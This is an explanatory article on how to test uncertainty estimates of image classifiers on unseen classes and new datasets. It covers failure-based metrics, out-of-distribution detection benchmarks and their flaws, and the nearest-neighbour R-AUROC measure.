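# Testing uncertainty estimates on unseen classes and datasets without uncertainty labels

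## Why the usual tests of uncertainty need known classes

Uncertainty quantification methods give each output of a machine learning model an uncertainty score, which people use to decide how much to trust that output. For example, a clinic might accept a model's reading of a scan when the score is low and send the scan to a radiologist when it is high. This only works if the scores are reliable, so they need to be tested.

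A classifier trained only to label photographs as "dog" or "cat" will mislabel any photograph of a fox. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the same example with an airplane and write that the model has "no hope of reaching a correct label". Datasets don't record how confident a model should be, so there is no correct value to compare with, say, 70% confidence in "dog". For photographs of dogs and cats, researchers instead check whether the model errs more often when it is less confident. This check can't distinguish good uncertainty estimates from bad ones on foxes, because the model is always wrong, whatever its confidence.

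Known classes are categories that appear among the labels in the training data. For a model trained on images of dogs and cats, foxes are an unseen class. The difference matters because many people start from a pretrained model and apply it to their own images, whose categories may be quite different. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *URL* that developers still had to train uncertainty estimates afresh for each task, and that earlier benchmarks tested the estimates on the same datasets used for training.

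### What a classifier computes

The layers of a typical image classifier turn the input x into an embedding, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a widely used image network). Similar inputs get embeddings that are close together. A final layer then turns the embedding into one score per known class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

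The model gives class $y$ the probability $q(y \mid x)$ for a picture $x$. These probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so an unseen class such as "fox" gets none. The model still computes an embedding for a picture of a fox, as it does for any other picture.

An uncertainty estimate u(x) is a number that a model assigns to an input x, and it should be higher when the output is likely to be worse. The simplest is one minus the top probability, $u(x) = 1 - \max_y q(y \mid x)$, which gives 0.12 in the example above. Another is the entropy, $-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

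Ensembles give a different kind of estimate, which measures how much several networks trained from different random starting points disagree on x. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the usual formula for this disagreement, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks had given "cat" 0.5, the averaged prediction would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero.

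Some models instead have an extra output that predicts a variance. In a model that predicts quantities, such as a person's age, this is the expected spread of the true value around the prediction. In a model that produces embeddings, it can be the width of a cloud around the input's embedding, with a wider cloud for a blurred photograph than for a sharp one. Kirchhof and colleagues accept any of these as u(x), since each gives one number per input.

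### Ambiguity, ignorance and regret

The two cases in the ensemble example correspond to two kinds of uncertainty that the literature distinguishes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, as with blur or ambiguity, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace both terms to risk analysis and reliability engineering, from which machine learning adopted them in the 2010s.

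Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the chosen model and the features available to it. For example, if a photograph is too dark to show whether an animal is a cat or a dog, more dark photographs won't help, but a sound recording might.

The model's expected loss makes this distinction more exact. For an input x, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probabilities of its labels. The *risk* at x is the model's average loss when the label is drawn from p. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest average loss that any predictor could have there. The *regret*, also called excess risk, is the risk minus the Bayes risk.

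Suppose 50 people look at one image, 30 label it "cat" and 20 label it "dog", and take these shares as the true probabilities. The model answers "dog". If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing (the 0/1 loss), then:

- the risk is the share of labels that differ from "dog", which is 0.6;
- the Bayes risk is what the best possible answer, "cat", would incur, which is 0.4;
- the regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

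No model can remove the 0.4, because the people themselves disagree. The 0.2 comes from the model. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the Bayes risk to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the regret to measure epistemic uncertainty, and *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) starts from the same split. In *DEUP*, the regret covers two shortcomings that people often don't distinguish: too little training data, and a family of models that could not fit the truth however much data it received.

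The numbers depend on the loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. Brier loss is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and a list with 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Both use the full probabilities. Suppose the model gave "dog" 0.7 and "cat" 0.3. The formulas from Paplhám and colleagues then give the following values.

| Loss | Risk | Bayes risk | Regret |
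|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Log (natural logarithm) | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Brier | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The rows use different units, so their values can't be compared. The same prediction can also have zero regret in one row and positive regret in another. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of an image whose true probability of being "cat" is 0.9, but to which a model assigns a probability of 0.55. The model's 0/1 regret is zero because it still picks the likelier class. Its log-loss regret is 0.29 and its Brier regret is 0.245 because 0.55 is far below the true probability.

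Most datasets have only one label per input, which is not enough to compute a regret. If the recorded label of the image above comes from one of the 20 people who said "dog", the answer "dog" simply counts as right. A few datasets have many human labels per input, but researchers designed the standard tests for datasets with one.

### Tests built on right and wrong answers

These tests start with a failure label, a term from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022). The failure label is 1 if the model's answer differs from the recorded label and 0 if they match. Four measures are common.

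**Calibration error** compares stated confidence with the observed share of right answers. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a bin holds 100 answers with an average confidence of 80% and 70 of them are right, its gap is 0.10. The result depends on the choice of bins. A model can also have zero calibration error even though its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes, for example if it is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer.

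**Log-likelihood** is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and 0.1 scores −2.30. A model scores best on average when its probabilities equal the true ones, which makes log-likelihood a proper scoring rule. Jaeger and colleagues object that it mixes the ordering of inputs with the calibration of the probabilities, and that it cannot be used for any u(x) that is not a probability.

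**AUROC for errors** depends only on how u(x) orders the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher u(x) than a randomly chosen right one. A random ordering gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. Suppose a model gets two images wrong, with u(x) of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with u(x) of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

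**Risk-coverage curves** are used in selective prediction, where a model may abstain on the inputs with the highest uncertainty. The evaluator accepts a growing share of the inputs (the coverage), starting with the lowest u(x), and plots the error rate among the accepted inputs. For the same five images, the error rate is 0 at 20% and 40% coverage, 1/3 at 60%, 1/4 at 80% and 2/5 at 100%. A smaller area under the curve is better.

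Researchers disagree over whether to prefer AUROC or the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) favours AUROC, because risk-coverage curves also reflect the classifier's accuracy. An ensemble makes fewer mistakes than a single network, so its curve lies lower even if it is no better at spotting the mistakes it does make. Jaeger and colleagues consider that dependence a merit, because many uncertainty methods alter the classifier and therefore change which errors there are to find. A method that makes the classifier worse may raise AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, but the area under the risk-coverage curve would penalise those mistakes. The choice seems to depend on whether one wants to evaluate the uncertainty estimate or the whole system, and someone about to deploy a classifier has good reason to evaluate the whole system.

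The choice of measure makes no difference for unseen classes. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that all four measures depend on whether the classification was correct, so they work only with known classes. The table shows this for the dog-and-cat classifier on a test set made up entirely of foxes.

| Measure | What it uses | Result on foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Share of right answers at each confidence level | Equals the average confidence, so at least 0.5 with two classes |
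| Log-likelihood | Probability given to the recorded label | Undefined, as "fox" has no probability |
| AUROC for errors | Pairs of a wrong and a right answer | Undefined, as no answer is right |
| Risk-coverage curve | Error rate among accepted inputs | Flat at 100%, whatever u(x) is |

Calibration error at least yields a number, but the only way to lower it is to be less confident about every fox alike.

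### Why ordinary labels are enough on familiar data

The usual tests work on known classes such as dogs and cats, even though the labels there record only the right answer and not the true uncertainty. An estimate could in principle do well on a test of right and wrong answers while having little to do with the uncertainty we care about.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the true probability that the model's answer at $x$ is wrong. Nobody can observe $\phi(x)$; a test shows only whether one answer matched one label. Still, Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) proved in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* that a score reaches the highest possible AUROC for errors if and only if it ranks the inputs in the same order as $\phi$, setting aside cases of probability zero.

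To see why, suppose the model has a probability of 0.1 of being wrong on one input and 0.4 on another. AUROC counts only pairs in which one answer is wrong and the other right. The chance that the second is wrong and the first right is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A score that ranks the second input higher therefore orders such pairs correctly six times as often as incorrectly. In general, the two chances differ by the difference between the two values of $\phi$, so every pair that a score orders against $\phi$ lowers its AUROC. Each label records only one random outcome, but the labels in a large test set together reveal which inputs the model is more likely to get wrong. The first half of the proof comes from an earlier result on ranking by Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008). Pignet and colleagues add the converse, that no score with a different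 order can tie for the maximum.

The highest possible AUROC is usually well below 1. If half the inputs have $\phi(x) = 0.1$ and the other half 0.4, a score that separates the halves perfectly still reaches only 0.70, because the classifier gets some of the safer inputs wrong and many of the riskier ones right. An AUROC of 0.70 can therefore be the best possible or mediocre, so it is informative mainly for comparing scores on the same classifier and data.

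The theorem concerns order, and a correct order does not require calibrated probabilities. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all logits by a constant. With two classes, this changes every confidence and therefore the calibration error, but not the order of the inputs or the AUROC. In an experiment on synthetic data, Pignet and colleagues found practically no correlation between a model's calibration error and how well its score followed the order of $\phi$.

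The researchers generated synthetic data from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class, so that they could calculate $\phi(x)$ exactly. They trained plain networks, ensembles and networks with random dropout under many settings, and compared each score's AUROC with its rank agreement with $\phi$. The two measures had a correlation of 0.95 across the scores, on a test set of only 400 points. On three real datasets where several people had judged each item, the correlation was 0.996 for ImageNet photographs, 0.83 for short texts and 0.65 for small images from CIFAR-10. The theorem describes an unlimited test set, and a real one adds noise, which may have lowered the CIFAR-10 correlation. The human judgements also only approximate the truth.

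For risk-coverage curves there is a closely related result. Pignet and colleagues show that for a fixed classifier with accuracy a, the area equals

$$(1-a)^2 + 2\,(1 - \mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a).$$

With an AUROC of 0.9, this gives 0.072 at 80% accuracy and 0.028 at 90%, so the same ability to spot errors looks more than twice as good on the more accurate classifier. Their definition of the area gives more weight to high coverages than the plain average along the curve that most benchmarks report. The formula does not hold exactly for that average, but the best ordering is the same. Paplhám and colleagues note that the optimal rule for declining inputs is a threshold on the risk at each input, a result that goes back to Chow (1970). Under 0/1 loss, that risk is $\phi(x)$.

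So a score that does best on these tests ranks inputs by total risk, without separating ambiguity from ignorance. The cat-or-dog image above has a risk of 0.6 and a regret of 0.2. Suppose people split 40, 30 and 30 percent among three classes on another image, and the model picks the most popular class. The risk is again 0.6, so AUROC for errors treats the two images alike, even though the regret on the second is zero.

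Pignet and colleagues propose a companion measure for those who care less about predictions that are correct by luck. It replaces the right-or-wrong label with one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. An uncertainty score does best on this measure when it ranks inputs by how little probability the model gave to the class that is truly most likely. This measure also needs the recorded label.

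The paper covers binary classification and suggests the usual extension to more classes, which compares each class with all the rest. The restriction to two classes seems minor for the AUROC theorem, since the argument about pairs depends only on whether each answer was wrong. A more important limit is that the test data must come from the same distribution as the training data. The paper explicitly excludes inputs from other distributions.

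### New datasets and unseen classes

"Elsewhere" can mean a new source or new classes. A dog-and-cat classifier may receive drawings of dogs and cats, or photographs of them from a cheap night camera. The source is new but the classes are known, so each picture still has a right answer that the model can give, and one can compute all four measures as before. Li and colleagues call this a covariate shift, a change in the inputs that preserves the labels, and use the term semantic shift only when unseen classes appear. Uncertainty estimates may well get worse on the night-camera photographs, but the standard tests will detect this.

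Whether a class is unseen depends on the list of labels, not on how unfamiliar the picture looks. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it is shown an ape from a breed absent from the training data, the image is new to the model, but "ape" is still the correct label. A photograph of a meerkat or a house number has no correct label on the list. A fox would have one if the classifier's two labels were "mammal" and "bird".

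Unseen classes can also come from the same source as the training data. In some of their experiments, Jaeger and colleagues removed a random 40% of the classes from a dataset before training and brought them back for the test. This changed the classes but kept the cameras and conditions the same. Applying a pretrained model to another dataset often changes both the classes and the conditions. If an uncertainty estimate does badly there, a single overall score cannot show which change caused it.

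Foxes add a second problem to the missing labels for true uncertainty. On dogs and cats, the failure label could replace those labels because $\phi(x)$ varied from picture to picture, and a large test set could reveal the order of the pictures by $\phi(x)$. For every fox, $\phi(x)$ equals 1, so a sharp portrait of a fox and a blurry picture of one behind a hedge count as the same error, although we would want a higher u(x) for the blurry picture.

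When foxes are mixed into a test set of dogs and cats, the model can get some answers right, so AUROC for errors can be computed again. But if most of the errors are foxes, the measure mainly reflects whether foxes as a group get higher uncertainty values than dogs and cats, and the order among the foxes has no effect on it. Testing that order requires another way to judge whether an output is right or wrong. One way is to check whether a fox's nearest neighbour in the embedding, among a collection of new photographs, is another fox. Kirchhof and colleagues based their measure, R-AUROC, on this check.

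## The view that uncertainty should be higher on unseen classes

Most researchers who test uncertainty on unseen classes compare foxes as a group with dogs and cats, not with each other. They consider an uncertainty estimate good if the foxes get higher values. This is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means identifying inputs that come from a different source or class than the training data. AUROC is again the usual measure, but here it is the chance that a randomly chosen fox has a higher u(x) than a randomly chosen dog or cat, whether or not the classifier labelled the dog or cat correctly.

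The main attraction of this test is that an evaluator has to know only which dataset each image came from, so any dataset without the known classes will do. It is also hard to dispute that a model should be more uncertain on unseen classes. If a dog-and-cat classifier labels a fox as a dog with 99% confidence, that confidence is a mistake, whatever the true uncertainty might be. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, did not have the true probabilities, but expected predictions to be closer to uniform on unseen classes than on known ones. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that epistemic uncertainty in particular should be higher on a domain not seen during training, because predictions there are less trustworthy.

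### Early experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and tested them on NotMNIST, which has images of letters of the same size. They compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. Both methods gave low entropy on digits. On letters, the entropy of the ensembles rose much faster as the number of networks grew, while dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero. The predictions of the networks in the ensemble differed least on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

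The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and tested on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). In a third experiment, they trained only on the dogs in ImageNet and tested on its other classes, and the uncertainty estimates improved with the size of the ensemble. This experiment best isolates the effect of unseen classes, because the training and test images come from the same dataset.

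*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, instead used corrupted images of known classes, to which the usual tests still apply. Jaeger and colleagues name it as one of the few exceptions in a field that otherwise tested uncertainty almost entirely on data from the training distribution.

### Near and far test sets

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such experiments into a standard benchmark with 40 methods and four training datasets. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to compare four ways of training a classifier.

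The benchmark divides the unseen data into near and far test sets. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are other photographs of objects, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so diverse that it is hard to say which other classes are near, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" therefore means something different for ImageNet, and detectors' lower scores on its near sets are partly due to how the sets were chosen.

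Besides AUROC, most papers report the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95). In OpenOOD, this is the share of known-class images that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unseen-class images. Many papers, including Li and colleagues', use the same name for the reverse, the share of unseen-class images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known-class ones. The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose 90% of foxes score above every dog and cat, and the other 10% score below every dog and cat. The AUROC is 0.9 and the reverse rate is 10%, but OpenOOD's rate is 100%, because flagging 95% of the foxes requires flagging every dog and cat.

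The table gives some of the AUROC values that Zhang and colleagues report. The first method uses the top softmax probability. The next two use distances between embeddings. One measures the distance to nearby training images. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the closest class average, adjusted for how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the logits.

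| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the weakest of these four on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet. The ImageNet results come from a ResNet-50 and don't carry over to all other networks. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same ImageNet test sets with a Swin-T network, and ASH's AUROC there is between 0.42 and 0.47 on every set, which is worse than chance. Hofman and colleagues warn that AUROC depends on the kind of shift in the test data as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure, and these results support that warning.

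OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the test images that detectors should accept. If dogs are a known class and foxes are not, a detector should accept a blurry dog and still flag a fox. Zhang and colleagues found this version considerably harder for all current methods, which suggests that detectors in the standard version are partly responding to a change in image conditions.

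### Known classes in the unseen data

The test is fair only if the "unseen" images contain no known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet and found that many of the images contain known classes.

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
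| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the picture also contains a known object. One photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a failure to detect an unseen class. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the picture for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images, the share of missed images fell by more than half in some cases.

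A rough calculation shows the effect on SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near sets for ImageNet. If a detector gave every truly unseen image a higher value than any known one, but treated the 41.6% with known objects like any other known image, its AUROC would be 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. To flag 95% of the whole set, it would have to flag 88% of the known-class images too. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.72 on SSB-hard for the top softmax probability, which is much closer to 0.79 than to 1. The highest achievable AUROC may be above 0.79, since known objects in the background are harder to recognise than those in ordinary ImageNet photographs.

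Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, and checked each of its 5,879 images themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. OpenOOD includes NINCO but averages its results with those for SSB-hard. The older sets are still common. For example, *DAVIS* (2026) reports results on Places, Textures, SSB-hard and ImageNet-O alongside NINCO.

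### Counting every unseen class as an error

Even with clean data, OOD detection does not measure whether the classifier is right. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a detector is rewarded for giving a low u(x) to any dog, including a dog misclassified as a cat. They prefer to use the failure label throughout, so that every fox counts as a failure. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers has no reason to care whether an error came from a fox or a misclassified dog.

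The obvious way to do this is to pool both kinds of error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed digits and letters, kept only the answers above a confidence threshold, and plotted their accuracy. Ensembles did well, but dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds because it gave some of the letters high confidence.

The trouble with pooling is that the result depends on the mix. Let $w$ be the share of the errors that fall on known classes. Then

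$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{known errors}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{unseen}},$$

where both terms on the right compare errors with correct answers. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 dogs and cats wrong, and the test set also has 1,000 foxes. Score A reaches 0.60 on the known errors and 0.95 on the foxes, and score B reaches 0.90 on both. The pooled values are 0.92 for A and 0.90 for B, so A wins even though it is barely useful on dogs and cats. With only 100 foxes, A drops to 0.78 and B stays at 0.90. Nobody knows in advance how many foxes a deployed classifier will meet, so the choice of mix is largely arbitrary.

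Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by removing the errors on known classes when they test unseen ones, so all the remaining failures are unseen-class images. They report other kinds of shift separately. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance beat the top softmax probability on unseen classes from CIFAR-10, with an average error rate among accepted images of 21.9% against 23.8%. But it did far worse on unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, at 15.8% against 7.0%. Across the study, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of shifts, and the methods designed for OOD detection had a clear advantage only on far test sets.

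Object detection, where a model draws boxes around the objects in an image, has a similar rule. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes a common protocol that counts every box on an unseen dataset as incorrect, even if it fits an object of an unseen class well. If foxes are an unseen class, for example, a box around a fox is treated the same as a box around empty grass.

### What an ideal detector measures

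The main objection to OOD detection as a test of uncertainty comes from asking which score would do best on it. Suppose an evaluator could choose any score and knew how common each kind of image is among dogs and cats, and among foxes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the image shows | Share of dogs and cats | Share of foxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange fur and a bushy tail | 1% | 60% | 60 |
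| A blurred animal | 9% | 35% | 3.9 |
| Anything else | 90% | 5% | 0.06 |

If the detector may flag at most 1% of the dogs and cats, it should flag the images with orange fur and a bushy tail, which catches 60% of the foxes. Spending the same allowance on blurred images would cover only a ninth of them and catch 3.9% of the foxes. In general, flagging an input $x$ costs $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ in false alarms and gains $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ in detections, where the two symbols are the densities of the known and the new data. The best plan is to start with the inputs that have the highest ratio

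$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

and continue until the allowance runs out. Any other plan with the same number of false alarms gives up some inputs with a high ratio for others with a lower one, and so catches fewer foxes. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. Since the ratio gives the most detections at every level of false alarms, it also gives the best possible AUROC and FPR@95.

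Paplhám and colleagues conclude that the ideal score depends on neither the labels nor the loss. Suppose someone relabels the dog and cat photographs as "indoors" and "outdoors" and trains a new classifier on them. Photographs of foxes now have a correct label, and the classifier may well get most of them right. The ratio doesn't change, so the ideal detector still flags the same fox photographs. Because the ideal score doesn't depend on the classifier's task, the test can hardly measure how uncertain the classifier should be.

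The ideal order can even conflict with the one we want. We want a blurred fox to have a higher u(x) than a sharp one, but in the table the sharp, bushy-tailed fox has a ratio of 60 and the blurred fox only 3.9, because blurred images of dogs and cats are also common. Ranking images by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.95, while ranking blurred images first and bushy tails second gives 0.90, so the estimate that treats foxes less sensibly scores higher.

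When the two datasets are easy to tell apart, the order among the foxes no longer affects the results. A score of 1 for every fox and 0 for every dog and cat has a perfect AUROC and an FPR@95 of zero. So does any score that gives the foxes random values between 1 and 2. Neither contains any information about which foxes are harder. If all the fox photographs came from a different camera, a score could separate the datasets using only a trace left by the camera, without any information about the animals. Zhang and colleagues left two older test sets out of OpenOOD because obvious artefacts in the images had made detection trivial.

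### Uncertainty about labels and uncertainty about origin

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining what a classifier's uncertainty measures. A classifier's probabilities show how unsure it is about which known label to assign, which differs from how unsure it is that the image belongs to any known class. A classifier can be confident in its label for an image from an unseen class, and it can be unsure which label to give an image from a known class.

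A model can have good reason to be uncertain about images from known classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several ImageNet classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that models are much less certain about these photographs than about others. This makes them hard to distinguish from images of unseen classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6 against ImageNet-OOD. The test therefore penalizes uncertainty estimates that correctly reflect ambiguity in known images.

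Images of unseen classes can also get confident answers. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the detectors based on logits missed over 60% of the unseen-class images on average when they accepted 95% of the known ones. They did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. Contamination may partly explain that result, since Bitterwolf and colleagues note that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. In a language example from the paper, a model trained to say whether one sentence follows from another missed over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have been confident because it was right.

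Using embeddings instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier learns only the features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. Larger models learn more features, but the gain is slow. Even with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier trained on both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD embeddings fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

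The argument extends even to epistemic uncertainty, which many researchers consider the right kind for detecting unseen classes. As the data from known classes grows without limit, epistemic uncertainty about the model's parameters vanishes, even though unseen classes such as foxes still exist. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting unseen classes as they added training data. However, they estimated uncertainty only for the last layer, on top of fixed embeddings, where enough data does determine the parameters. In a full network, many parameter settings could give the same predictions for every dog and cat but different ones for foxes, and more data on dogs and cats would not narrow them down. The experiment therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty can vanish while unseen classes remain, but probably not that it must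 do so in every ensemble.

Researchers usually read these results as a criticism of detectors, but the results matter just as much for evaluating uncertainty estimates. If an estimate can be right about label uncertainty and still detect unseen classes badly, a low detection score is weak evidence against it.

### When detection is the goal

OOD detection is still useful when people want to know whether an input is foreign, as they sometimes do, so that they can call in a human or, as Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest, steer a machine towards a safe state. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose errors one could count. For these uses, AUROC against a realistic set of foreign inputs measures success directly, and the density ratio is the right quantity to estimate.

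Nobody can estimate the ratio from dogs and cats alone, because it depends on what else might turn up. Li and colleagues tried adding an "anything else" class, training a network on keyboards and porcupines with cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Training a model to be uncertain on a large set of outliers helped on most of their benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by over 10 points on altered images of known classes.

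A classifier in use usually has to avoid both foreign inputs and ordinary mistakes. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study a formulation that covers both. The model must accept at least a share $t$ of the known-class inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise a weighted sum of its average loss on the known inputs it accepts, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the share of foreign inputs it accepts, with weight $\alpha$. They prove that the best rule declines the inputs with the highest values of

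$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

where $r(x)$ is the classifier's risk at $x$ if the input belongs to a known class. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, the ratio has a weight of 0.9. An ambiguous picture with a risk of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.1 scores 0.59, and a clear picture with a risk of 0.02 and a ratio of 0.6 scores 0.56, so the model would decline them almost equally readily for quite different reasons. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) had derived a similar rule, which compares the top class probability with the density ratio.

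This formulation takes both the labels and the loss into account through $r(x)$, which detection was criticised for ignoring. It also makes the choice of mix explicit, because $\alpha$ sets how much an accepted fox matters relative to an ordinary error. Franc and colleagues prove that no method can learn the best rule from known-class data alone without assumptions about the distributions, so their own method also uses unlabelled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use, some of which are foreign. But every accepted fox still adds the same penalty, whether it is sharp or blurred. An evaluator who wants to know which foxes a model handles worse needs a task on which the model can succeed with some foxes and fail with others.

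## The view that uncertainty should rank the errors within new data

Finding another picture of the same kind of animal is such a task. Suppose we give the dog-and-cat classifier new photographs of foxes, wolves and badgers. If the nearest neighbour of a sharp fox photo in the embedding is another fox, the model has placed the photo well, even though it has no class for foxes. If the nearest neighbour of a blurry fox photo is a badger, the model has made an error. Kirchhof and colleagues count such errors in their benchmark, URL (Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning), and check whether they occur on the images with the highest u(x). They compare the new images only with one another, not with the dogs and cats from training.

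### Uncertainty as predicted loss

Following *DEUP*, Kirchhof and colleagues assume that an uncertainty estimate u(x) predicts the model's loss on an input x, and the benchmark rests on this assumption. For a model that predicts a quantity and is scored by squared error, the expected loss of the best prediction is the variance of the true value, so u(x) should rise with that variance. For a classifier under the 0/1 loss, u(x) should rise with the probability that the predicted label is wrong.

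The same premise applies to a model that outputs an embedding, provided there is a loss for embeddings. Researchers who train embeddings already used Recall@1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour has the same class label. For a single image, the loss is 0 if the neighbour's class is right and 1 if it is wrong. The labels come from the test dataset, so computing the loss doesn't require the list of training classes. Image search relies on the same property. Warburg, Miani and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Metric Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Image Retrieval*, note that a search system built on nearest neighbours can handle new classes without retraining.

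### Computing R-AUROC

Kirchhof and colleagues call their measure R-AUROC. An evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Run the trained model, unchanged, on every image in the new test set, and store each image's embedding, u(x) and class label.
2. For each image, find the other image with the most similar embedding.
3. Mark the neighbour as right if the two labels match and as wrong if they differ.
4. Take the share of right neighbours. This is Recall@1.
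5. Compute the AUROC with which u(x) separates the images with a wrong neighbour from those with a right one. This is R-AUROC.

Benchmarks for embeddings already computed Recall@1, and the rest takes four extra lines of code.

Suppose the test set has six images. Four have a correct neighbour, with u(x) of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and two have a wrong one, with u(x) of 0.5 and 0.6. Recall@1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Pairing each image that has a wrong neighbour with each that has a correct one gives eight pairs. The uncertainty u(x) orders six of them correctly, because 0.5 and 0.6 are both higher than 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but lower than 0.7. R-AUROC is therefore 6/8, or 0.75.

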